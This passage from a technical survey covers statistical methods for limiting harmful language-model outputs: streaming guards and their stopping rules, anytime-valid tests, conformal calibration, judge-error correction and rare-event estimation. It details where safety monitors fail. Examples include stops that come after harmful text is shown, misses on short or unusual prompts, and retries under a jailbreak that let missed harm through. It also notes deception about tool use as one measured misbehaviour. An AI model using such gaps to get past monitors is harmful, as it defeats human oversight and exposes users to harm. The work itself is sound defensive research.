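Checking the additive bound takes even more samples. Ruling out a forecast of 0.001% at a single prefix would take about 300,000 harmless samples, so nobody can realistically confirm by sampling that the forecast rises by no more than 0.001% per token. The practical way to keep to such a small allowance is to use a function $B$ whose rise the software can calculate exactly.

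### When the model or the prompts change

Suppose a developer calibrates a forecaster on the uniform toy model and then deploys it with the model that memorised the code. At the prefix 73, it forecasts a 1% chance of a harmful ending, but the true probability is 81%. With a 5% threshold, the developer expects to interrupt at most 0.2% of responses. The software actually interrupts 72.9%, the share that reaches 730, so the failure is easy to notice. With a 20% threshold, the software would let responses that reach 730 continue because the forecast there is only 10%, although nine in ten of them are about to become harmful.

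Kavumba and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect with StreamGuard. They kept the network and test responses the same and changed only which models wrote the training continuations.

| Models that wrote the continuations | On time | Late | Never triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

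They advise against continuation models that refuse too readily, because these make the targets too low. A mixture of continuation models makes the forecaster less dependent on one model's behavior, but its targets are not the forecast risk of any single model. Ville's inequality and the additive bound apply to the forecasts of one particular decoder.

An exact forecast should stay accurate when the mix of prompts changes, because it already takes the whole prompt into account. But a trained network's forecast for a prefix depends partly on the outcomes of similar prefixes in its training data. Suppose half the training responses with a certain kind of opening became harmful. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer relative to harmless ones in ordinary traffic, only about 1% of responses with that opening become harmful there, and a network that still forecasts 50% will stop many harmless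 answers. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard only on harmful prompts. Before relying on it for general traffic, a developer would need to check its forecasts on ordinary requests and with the model and temperature in use.

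## Setting a stopping threshold with imperfect scores

The guarantees for forecast limits hold only if the software has exact forecasts or a function whose rise it can control. Most products have neither and instead use a *streaming guard*, a classifier that reads a response while the model is writing it, scores each token or sentence for harm, and stops the response when the scores meet some rule. Any score can be too high or too low, so a developer needs to know how often the scores and the rule together lead to the wrong decision on a complete response.

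### What gets past a guard

Let $H$ be the event that the response would be harmful if nothing stopped it. The guard's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses it stops, and its miss rate $m$ is the share of harmful responses it lets through. A harmful response reaches the user only if the model would write one and the guard misses it:

$$P(\text{harm delivered})=P(H)\times m .$$

A stop that comes after the user has read the harmful part counts as a miss.

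Accuracy per token does not determine $m$. Suppose every harmful response contains 50 harmful tokens, and two guards each flag 90% of them. The first guard's errors fall at random, so it flags at least one token in practically every harmful response, and its $m$ is close to zero. The second guard misses every harmful token in one harmful response out of ten, so its $m$ is 10%. In the toy example, a guard that labels every digit safe is correct for 99.9975% of the uniform model's digits but misses every leak of the code.

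*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) measured how often ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that rescores the answer after each sentence, interrupts a response. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and 28.5% of benign ones. If 1% of a product's answers would be harmful without the guard, complete harmful answers would still make up about 0.05% of all answers with it. The guard would also interrupt about 29% of all answers, and only 3% of those would have been harmful.

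The 95.0% figure also overstates the guard's protection, because users see the text before the stop. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer, but the guard withheld only 87.7% of the harmful text overall.

### Rules for turning scores into a stop

The simplest rule stops the response the first time a score reaches a threshold. A single misleading word can trigger this rule, so several guards require more evidence before stopping the response.

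Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two flagged tokens in a row to stop a response. HaloGuard 2.0 needs either two fairly high scores in a row or one very high score. Lenin and colleagues added the single-score option so the rule could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens, such as a leaked PIN. Rules that wait for a long run of high scores miss short harmful responses, but they still get good average scores on benchmarks with long ones. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 needs three high scores in a row, so it cannot stop a two-token answer.

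The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), by Li and colleagues, counts flagged tokens wherever they occur and stops the response at the $k$-th. Raising $k$ increased the share of stopped responses that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses it caught from about 99% to 91%.

Another approach is to train the score so that it rarely falls. If a score never falls, its highest value is its last, so a guard that checks every token flags the same responses as one that checks only the finished text. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for every drop in the score during training. It also trains the first ten scores of each response towards safe and the last ten towards the label of the whole response. This needs no token labels, but it trains the guard as if harm never starts in the first few words, which is often wrong.

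With any of these rules, the model has already produced the tokens between the start of the harm and the stop. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short buffer of text when even a small leak would be serious. For the four-digit code, a buffer of one digit is enough if the score detects the complete code.

### How repeated checks add false alarms

Suppose each check of a harmless response has a probability $a$ of a false alarm, and the checks are independent. With a single threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm over $T$ tokens is $1-(1-a)^T$, the same formula as for hazards. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token gives a 9.5% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 tokens.

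Real checks are not independent, because consecutive scores cover almost the same text. If $a=0.01\%$ of responses trigger each check, the share that trigger at least one check over 1,000 tokens can be anywhere from 0.01%, if the same responses trigger every check, to 10%, if no response triggers more than one. A developer has to measure this share on complete responses.

Requiring more than one flag before stopping helps most when errors are independent. If 1% of harmless tokens get a flag, a single-flag rule stops almost every harmless response of 1,000 tokens, while a rule of two flags in a row stops about 9%. The benefit is smaller in practice because a word that causes a false flag at one token is still in the text at the next and can cause another. If the count never resets, longer harmless responses are more likely to be stopped. If 0.1% of harmless tokens get a flag, a rule of five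 flags in total stops about 0.4% of harmless responses at 1,000 tokens but 97% at 10,000.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of repeated checks while testing the SCM. They trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then ran them on the growing text after every token. This raised a 7-billion-parameter classifier's false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 36.8% and lowered its miss rate from 7.7% to 1.6%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, false alarms rose from 1.9% to 20.8%, while misses hardly changed. Part of the increase is probably because the classifiers were not trained on unfinished text. The SCM, which is trained on token labels, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 2.8% at 7 billion parameters.

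The Kelp experiments isolate the effect of a steadier score. On the WildGuard test set, Kelp without the new training loss had an F1 score of 0.843 when only the last token counted and 0.509 when any token could trigger a stop. With the loss, the scores were 0.846 and 0.833. The loss barely changed F1 at the last token but removed most of the drop in F1 from checking at every token.

An F1 score can also fail to show that a guard flags almost every response. On two image benchmarks in the same paper, three older detectors have any-token F1 scores that agree to within 0.0001. Detectors that flag every response would get identical scores, so these three probably flag almost everything.

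### Four guards compared

The table compares four guards by the token labels in their training data, their stopping rules and measured results. Each F1 score is an average over several public benchmarks of harmful and harmless responses.

| Guard | Token labels | Stopping rule | Results on complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (2025) | First unsafe token | Two flags in a row | F1 of 81.0% on six benchmarks |
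| SCM (2025) | Content words in harmful sentences | $k$ flags in total | 2.3% false alarms and 2.8% misses on its own test set |
| NExT-Guard (2026) | None | One score above a threshold | F1 of 84.3% on three benchmarks |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (2026) | Everything after the harm begins | One very high score, or two high scores in a row | 14.3% false alarms and 19.5% misses; F1 of 83.6% on six benchmarks |

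Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers looked for the first unsafe token by sampling continuations from every prefix. They took the earliest prefix for which most continuations were unsafe and had a language model confirm the choice. The search therefore depends on what is likely to follow a prefix, although the guard is meant to recognise text that is already unsafe.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token labels. It starts from a guard trained on complete responses and splits the guard's internal activations into many features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents each activation pattern with a few active features. It keeps about 32 features that are much more active in unsafe responses than in safe ones, and scores each token with a weighted sum of these features.

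The SCM's low error rates and its F1 score of 97% come from a test set that Li and colleagues built and labelled in the same way as its training data. When Fang and colleagues ran it on three other benchmarks, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 77.0% for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model.

NExT-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes almost entirely from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model scored 63.7%. NExT-Guard was behind on BeaverTails. HaloGuard 2.0 also did much better than Qwen3Guard-Stream on SafeRLHF, but worse on three of the other five benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0's scores may be somewhat inflated because Lenin and colleagues used an earlier version's errors on the same six benchmarks to design new training data, though they screened out near-copies of the test responses.

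The definition of harm can affect the scores as much as the choice of guard. Qwen (2025) labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a user can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In tests on prompts, switching the largest non-streaming guard from strict to loose lowered its F1 score on the Aegis benchmark from 91.4% to 76.0% and raised it on ToxicChat from 68.9% to 82.8%.

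These F1 scores don't give the miss rate, which the formula for delivered harm requires, and they depend on the share of harmful responses in the test. With HaloGuard 2.0's pooled error rates, the F1 score would be about 83% if half of the responses were harmful and about 10% if 1% were. With the same thresholds, its miss rate was 7.0% on HarmBench and 30.1% on WildGuardTest.

Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the SCM tended to stop well before that token, which Fang and colleagues see as a sign that these guards react to keywords. But the guards could equally be predicting correctly that the response will become harmful. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the guards also stop harmless responses to similar prompts.

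Lenin and colleagues ran such a test with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but only one turns harmful partway through. An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 stopped only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs. It stopped both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the harmless one. Its flags depended mostly on the prompt, since the first flag on the harmful responses typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

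Lenin and colleagues trained the guard further on matched pairs, which taught it to read the response. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones because this improved the benchmark scores. In one round of development, averaging raised the F1 score from 76.3% to 81.0% but lowered recall at the onset of harm from 72.6% to 47.6%. A developer who chooses a guard by its F1 score may therefore get one that stops harmful responses later.

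### Tests that stay valid at every token

Statisticians have a standard way to check evidence repeatedly without accumulating false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents to judge whether a series of steps will end in a correct result. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a plain threshold on harmful text and mathematics.

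The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption it keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null is that the response is fine. After each token, the software computes the *likelihood ratio*

$$L_t=\frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{harmful})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{harmless})},$$

which compares how probable the scores so far are in harmful and in harmless responses. It stops the response when $L_t\ge 1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

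By Bayes' rule, $L_t$ is the odds of harm given the scores so far, divided by the odds at the start. Among harmless responses, these odds are not expected to rise, and the false-alarm bound for value-filtered decoding relies on the same fact. Since $L_t$ starts at 1, Ville's inequality implies that, for a harmless response, the probability of $L_t$ ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the response is. Tests with this property are called *anytime-valid*.

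The table gives the value of $L_t$ in the toy example when the scores reveal the digits exactly.

| Digits so far | $L_t$, uniform model | $L_t$, memorised code |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 73 | 101 | 2.2 |
| 730 | 1,111 | 4.7 |
| 7309 | infinite | infinite |

With $\alpha=1\%$, the software stops a response when the ratio reaches 100. It stops the uniform model at 73, which interrupts 0.99% of its harmless responses. It doesn't stop the model that memorised the code until 7309, when the code is complete. Stopping that model at 730 would interrupt 21% of its harmless responses, far more than $\alpha$ allows, so limiting false alarms means waiting until the harm is done.

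In practice nobody knows the two probabilities in the ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate $L_t$ from the output of a classifier trained for each step on labelled examples. The proof does not cover estimates, so the false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ even with the threshold at $1/\alpha$. Schirmer and colleagues observed this on Mistral-7B's attempts at mathematics problems when they set the limit at 5% or 10%.

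Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a second version that sets the threshold from data. They record the highest ratio each correct run reaches and choose a threshold high enough that, with confidence $1-\delta$, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new correct runs will exceed it. Using each run's maximum accounts for the repeated checks. The method needs at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\alpha)$ correct runs, which is 299 for $\alpha=1\%$ and 95% confidence. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run.

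An infinite threshold satisfies the guarantee, since a guard that never stops a response has no false alarms. A score that carries no information also satisfies it, because $L_t$ then stays at 1. In Schirmer and colleagues' results, the miss rate varied considerably under the same guarantee. Monitors that used the SCM's scores caught nearly all harmful responses on FineHarm, the SCM's dataset. Monitors that used scores from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught less than 80% on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on both datasets.

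### Starting from the assumption that the response is harmful

Sadhuka and colleagues say that a user who cares more about misses can swap the two hypotheses, but Schirmer and colleagues say that tests of this kind can control only false alarms. Swapping works, but the software must then treat undecided responses differently.

With the null "this response is harmful", the ratio turns upside down. Among harmful responses, the expected next value of $1/L_t$ is never above its present value, so the chance that $1/L_t$ ever reaches $1/\beta$ is at most $\beta$. Crossing this threshold is evidence that the response is harmless. The software must therefore hold the text back until the ratio crosses, and must never show a response for which it does not. The miss rate is then at most $\beta$, and

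$$P(\text{harm delivered})\le\beta\,P(H).$$

If the software instead shows text by default and only watches for evidence of harm, swapping the hypotheses gives no guarantee about misses.

This causes little delay for the four-digit code. Any wrong digit rules out a leak, so the software can release 90% of the uniform model's responses after one digit and 99% after two. An essay is harder, because its second page can be dangerous even if the first is harmless. The ratio may not cross the threshold until the response is nearly finished, which is too late for the user to benefit from streaming. If the scores carry no information, the software never releases anything.

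### Calibrating a threshold on complete responses

A simpler method keeps the single threshold and chooses it from labelled examples. The developer runs the guard on $n$ complete harmless responses and records the highest score in each. Suppose $k$ of them reach a proposed threshold. *Conformal risk control* accepts the threshold if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 responses and $\varepsilon=5\%$, up to 49 may reach the threshold.

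The proof uses a ranking of the responses by their highest score. If a new harmless response comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. When the developer sets the threshold just above the 50th-highest score, the new response can trigger a stop only by ranking in the top 50, which has a 5% chance. The proof does not require the scores to be accurate or the checks at different tokens to be independent.

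The same method can limit misses. The developer takes $n_0$ harmful responses and sets the threshold so that at most $k$ of them score below it. The miss rate for new harmful responses is then at most $(k+1)/(n_0+1)$. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 harmful responses, and with only 99 the threshold must catch all of them. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. Multiplying the limit by the share of harmful responses in the traffic gives an upper bound on the share of all responses that are harmful, as the labels define harm, and still delivered.

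A single threshold can be set to limit either false alarms or misses, and the quality of the scores then determines the other rate. Schirmer and colleagues tested miss control only on mathematics, where strict limits on misses led to many false alarms. Better scores reduce this trade-off. In a test with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions with scores from a trained verifier, but only about half with the model's own token probabilities.

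The plain threshold compared well with E-valuator. On mathematics, it caught somewhat fewer wrong solutions but stopped them much earlier, about halfway through. On the harmful text, it again stopped responses earlier. It also requires less estimation, because E-valuator needs a separate classifier for every step.

The 5% limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 999 harmless responses, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across sets, so it will often be above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the true rate within the limit for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. This version needs a higher threshold and usually more data.

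### Several filters at once

Many products filter for more than one problem. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a series of filters in order of priority, each with a score, a threshold and an action. The first filter might refuse to answer when an unsafety score is too high, and the second might add a warning when the model seems uncertain. Only the first filter to trigger takes effect.

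Each action has a cost to the provider, and each filter has a budget for its expected cost. The algorithm lowers the first filter's threshold as far as its budget allows, then repeats this for each later filter on the responses that remain. A basic version uses average costs in the calibration data and does not guarantee that expected costs stay within budget. The full version adds a conformal correction that provides this guarantee and leaves only an amount on the order of $1/n$ of each budget unused.

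They tested both versions on PKU-SafeRLHF with three filters, two for safety and one for uncertainty, and aimed to keep responses as helpful as possible within the three budgets. A language model supplied scores, and the uncertainty filter used *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. On new data, each filter came close to its budget, and both versions did better on helpfulness than the methods they were compared with.

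These budgets limit how much the software intervenes and don't directly limit harm. Suppose each refusal counts as 1 and the budget is an average of 0.05 per response, so the software may refuse at most 5% of responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, at least half of the harmful ones get through, even with perfect scores. A provider who wants to limit misses has to calibrate the threshold on harmful responses, as described above.

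### When the new responses are different

The ranking argument works only if the calibration responses and the new response are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic satisfy this. So the mix of prompts, the model, the sampling settings and the way of labelling harm all have to stay the same.

Ten responses to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 exchangeable examples, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other and a new user brings a new prompt. A developer could address this by keeping one response per prompt. Exchangeability also fails when users, including deliberate attackers, rephrase a request after the guard stops a response, because their next prompt depends on what the guard did.

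Even with exchangeable data, the result is an average over prompts, because the prompt is part of the random draw. As with $P(H)$, the average miss rate can be low while the rate for some prompts is high. Suppose 1% of harmful responses come from one kind of request. A guard with a miss rate of 1% may miss all of those and catch every other harmful response. For a prompt of that kind, $m$ is 100% and the guard does not reduce $P(H)$ at all.

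HaloGuard 2.0's overall miss rate of 19.5% combines six benchmarks, so it depends on the mix of requests. If the traffic came to resemble WildGuardTest, the miss rate would rise to about 30%, even with the same guard and thresholds. Calibrating separately for each type of request would help, but each type would need its own harmful examples.

Updating the model also causes a problem, because the old calibration responses no longer represent what it writes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this for specialist models that keep learning after deployment, such as a hospital's question-answering system. An automatic check passes or fails each answer, and might fail one for giving the wrong dosage. The software may release answers at a given confidence threshold only after it has rejected the null hypothesis that more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the answers allowed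 by that threshold will fail.

The evidence for a threshold is a running product that starts at 1. Each pass raises it slightly, and each failure lowers it by much more. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected product never rises, so the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With $\alpha=5\%$, the method's step-size rule lets a pass multiply the product by at most about 1.003, so reaching 20 takes more than 1,000 passes even with no failures. Testing several thresholds at once requires stronger evidence for each.

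This test limits the failure rate among released answers over a series of answers, whereas the tests above follow the tokens of one response. With high probability, that rate stays below $\alpha$ plus a margin at every point in time, and the margin shrinks as the system releases more answers. The guarantee holds without exchangeable data, provided that looser thresholds are riskier and the risk does not drift too much between resets. It covers only failures that the automatic check can detect. A dosage rule is easy to check automatically, but checking for open-ended harm would require another imperfect classifier.

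## Checking and measuring complete responses

A developer can check any claimed bound on $P(H)$ by generating complete responses and counting the harmful ones. Checking complete responses can also replace a token-level limit, if the software shows the user nothing until the whole response has passed.

### Setting up the test

A measured rate applies only to the setup that produced it, so the tester should fix the setup before looking at the results. The prompts can be a fixed list or random draws from a stated source. The token-level limit must be on, because it changes which responses the system can produce. The temperature and other sampling settings must match the product's.

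The judge should be separate from the model that enforces the limit. If the same model does both, the test can't detect harm that the model misses. InferenceGuard's safety rates have this limitation.

The tester also has to choose whether to count responses or prompts. One harmful response per 1,000 responses is a different result from one prompt per 1,000 with at least one harmful response in 50 tries. If the software stops a response partway, the judge should label the text that the user saw. Refusals count as harmless but need a separate total, because a system that refuses every prompt would have a harmful-response rate of zero.

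### What a clean test shows

Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of a harmful response. The chance of $n$ harmless responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, a clean test rules out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the solution of $(1-p)^n=0.05$:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3. Zhang and colleagues used 83 red-team prompts for RSA. If that many independent trials produced no harmful responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful responses would still be 3.5%.

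| Trials | Upper limit with no harmful responses | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 83 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 29,956 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Refuting a bound can take far fewer trials than supporting it. Three harmful responses in 300 trials would be strong evidence against a bound of 0.1%, because if the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing three or more would be only 0.4%.

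The 95% describes how often the method is right across all the tests it is used on, so it doesn't apply to results chosen because they look good. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 83 prompts each, and publishes only a result with no harmful responses. If every version has a true rate of 3.5%, the chance that at least one version produces such a result is about 64%.

### Many samples from few prompts

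Testers often draw several responses to each prompt, which violates the assumption of independence. If a tester draws 30 responses to each of 100 prompts and all 3,000 are harmless, the average $P(H)$ for those prompts is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.

We can infer much less about new prompts from this result. If 2.9% of prompts always led to harm and the others never did, 100 random prompts would include none of the harmful ones about 5% of the time. A test that finds no harmful responses therefore cannot rule out an average $P(H)$ of 2.9% over new prompts. In this case, sampling 30 responses per prompt gives no more information than sampling one.

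Real prompts are less extreme and are usually described by the correlation $\rho$ between responses to the same prompt. With $m$ responses per prompt, the variance of the measured rate is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent trials. For $m=30$ and $\rho=0.2$, the factor is 6.8, so 3,000 responses give about as much precision as 440 independent ones. A test that finds no harmful responses gives no estimate of $\rho$. For measuring the average risk over a source of prompts, drawing one response to each of 3,000 prompts is better. Drawing many responses to one prompt is useful when that prompt is itself the concern, for example because an attacker has found it and will keep sending it.

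### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge with known error rates allows a simple correction. Let $r$ be the share of responses that the judge flags, $s$ its sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). Flags come from both kinds of response, so

$$r=s\,P(H)+f\,\big(1-P(H)\big),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(H)=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

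Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags 1% of responses, the estimate is $0.005/0.795$, or about 0.63%. The judge would flag 0.5% of responses even if none were harmful.

The tester has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from responses that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Its main ingredient is the variance

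$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-P)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+P^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $P$ is the corrected estimate, $n$ is the number of test responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses with human labels. Suppose the example used 10,000 test responses, 1,000 labelled harmless ones and 200 labelled harmful ones. The standard error is then 0.31 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 1.2%. Some 83% of the variance comes from uncertainty about $f$. When harm is rare, extra labels are therefore most useful on harmless responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set and then dividing the remaining labels according to the error rates it reveals.

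A test with no flagged responses also needs a correction. The flagged share is at least $s\,P(H)$, where $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, so the tester divides the upper limit on that share by $s$. With 80% sensitivity, 83 responses without a flag give an upper limit of 4.4% on $P(H)$, and showing that $P(H)$ is below 0.1% takes 3,744 responses without a flag. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a hypothesis test that uses estimated true and false positive rates in this way. For the judge in the example, a limit of 1% on harm corresponds to a limit of about 1.3% on flags.

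Judges do much worse than this on jailbreak attempts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best-balanced of the candidate groups of judge models, which the benchmark uses, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A perfectly safe system would therefore have a measured rate of hazardous responses of about 38%. The paper warns against treating its absolute rates as precise and uses them mainly to compare systems.

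*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that five attack methods produced and a widely used judge flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. Because people labelled only flagged responses, their labels don't show how many harmful responses the judge missed.

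Angell and colleagues used the same judge with an equivalent cutoff on 10,000 responses to each request. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless responses, 63% of requests would still get at least one false flag. Some of the requests that seemed to produce harm eventually may therefore never have done so, although plain requests are probably easier to judge than jailbreaks.

Comparing two systems is harder than measuring one. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful responses changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested cases where the errors also depend on the model, using judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. In biology, one judge's $s-f$ was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Applying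 one set of error rates to both models can then make the worse model look better, with apparently high confidence. A developer who compares a system with its token limit on and off could have the same problem, because the limit may change the style of the responses. Labeling some responses from each version is safer.

When responses are also grouped by prompt, a *cluster bootstrap* can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to measure how often pairs of peer reviews made similar points. It redrew whole papers, with all their pairs of reviews, 10,000 times. Each time it also redrew the judge's error rates and recalculated the corrected estimate. For harm, one would redraw prompts instead of papers. The method needs some flagged responses, because redrawing from a test with none always gives another test with none.

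### Rates too low to sample directly

*Importance sampling* draws responses from a more dangerous model $g$ and then corrects for the difference:

$$P(H\mid x)=E_{y\sim g}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1\{H\}\right].$$

We weight each harmful response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under $g$. To measure how often the uniform toy model prints 7309, we can use the model that memorised the code as $g$. About 66 of 100 samples from it will be the code, each with a weight of $0.0001/0.6561$, so the average over all 100 is close to 0.01%. This estimate is as accurate as one from 1.9 million samples of the uniform model.

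The method is accurate only if $g$ produces every important kind of harm. Suppose 1234 is also a secret code, so that the true $P(H)$ is 0.02%. The model that memorised 7309 almost never writes 1234, and 100 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. The estimate will stay near 0.01%, and nothing in the sample will show that it is too low.

Angell and colleagues make $g$ from the real model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they mix $g$'s token probabilities with the real model's, or switch to the real model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.01%. The comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 ordinary samples. It therefore doesn't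 directly check much smaller estimates, such as the one-in-eight-million figure mentioned earlier.

The method needs the model's weights and the probability of each response under the system being tested. If a token-level limit only rescales token probabilities, as Anchored Decoding does, the software can calculate that probability. For a search like InferenceGuard, it is impractical to compute because it depends on all the candidates the search might have sampled and discarded.

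*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses *sequential Monte Carlo*, which doesn't require weights. This method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. For the four-digit code, a tester could estimate how often the first digit is right, then how often the second is right among those cases, and so on. Each of the four probabilities is 10%, which takes few samples to measure, and their product is 0.01%. But the tester needs a graded score to define the steps, and a yes-or-no judge doesn't provide one.

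Eshra and colleagues tested the method on responses that were much too long or repetitive, which are easy to grade, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. They varied the prompt and always took the model's most probable next token. They made the prompts by using random numbers to select tokens from another model's vocabulary, so they describe the results as benchmarks for comparing models, not as rates to expect with real users.

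### Forecasting behaviour at deployment

A test set may have 1,000 prompts and a product may receive millions, so the most dangerous prompt will probably be one that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate $P(H)$ for every test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that $-\ln P(H)$ for the worst prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If $P(H)$ is 0.0001% for the worst of 100 prompts and 0.01% for the worst of 1,000, the factor is 1.5. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

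When 900 prompts were used to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts of the chance of at least one harmful output over the whole deployment were typically off by a factor of about 20. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. The prompts for the test and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, which would not be the case if attackers adapted to the model.

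Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their own estimates. If $P(H)$ is above some level for a share $u$ of prompts, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds that level is $1-(1-u)^n$. They estimated the shares from 30% of their paraphrased requests and predicted the results for the other 70% well.

Estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use requires prompts from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's replies with a new model's. They used the new replies to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deception about tool use, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst error for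 GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, where the forecast for one behaviour was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the true rate was 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one.

On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Where rates changed by at least half, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. Both the forecasts and the later rates are shares that a grader model flagged, so agreement between them doesn't show that the grader is right. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

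### Holding the response back

A company can also have its software generate each response in full, check it once, and show it only if it passes. If the checker misses a share $m$ of harmful responses to a prompt, and the software refuses whenever a response fails, the user receives a harmful response with probability $m\,P(H)$. This method needs no composition rule, and the user sees no part of a blocked response. Conformal calibration on complete responses, described in the previous section, can limit $m$ on average over prompts.

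*Rejection sampling* tries again after a failure, which avoids many refusals. Let $a$ be the probability that a single response passes, whether or not it is harmful. With up to $N$ independent attempts, the probability of delivering harm is

$$\frac{m\,P(H)}{a}\,\Big(1-(1-a)^N\Big)\ \le\ N\,m\,P(H).$$

On most prompts, the extra attempts add little risk. If $P(H)$ is 10%, $m$ is 5% and the checker wrongly rejects 2% of harmless responses, the risk is 0.50% with one attempt and 0.56% with unlimited attempts. If a successful jailbreak raises $P(H)$ to 99%, the same checker lets a harmful response through 5% of the time with one attempt, 14% with three and 83% with unlimited attempts, because most of the responses that eventually pass are harmful ones it missed. Allowing only one or two attempts before refusing keeps most of the protection.

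### Safety hacking

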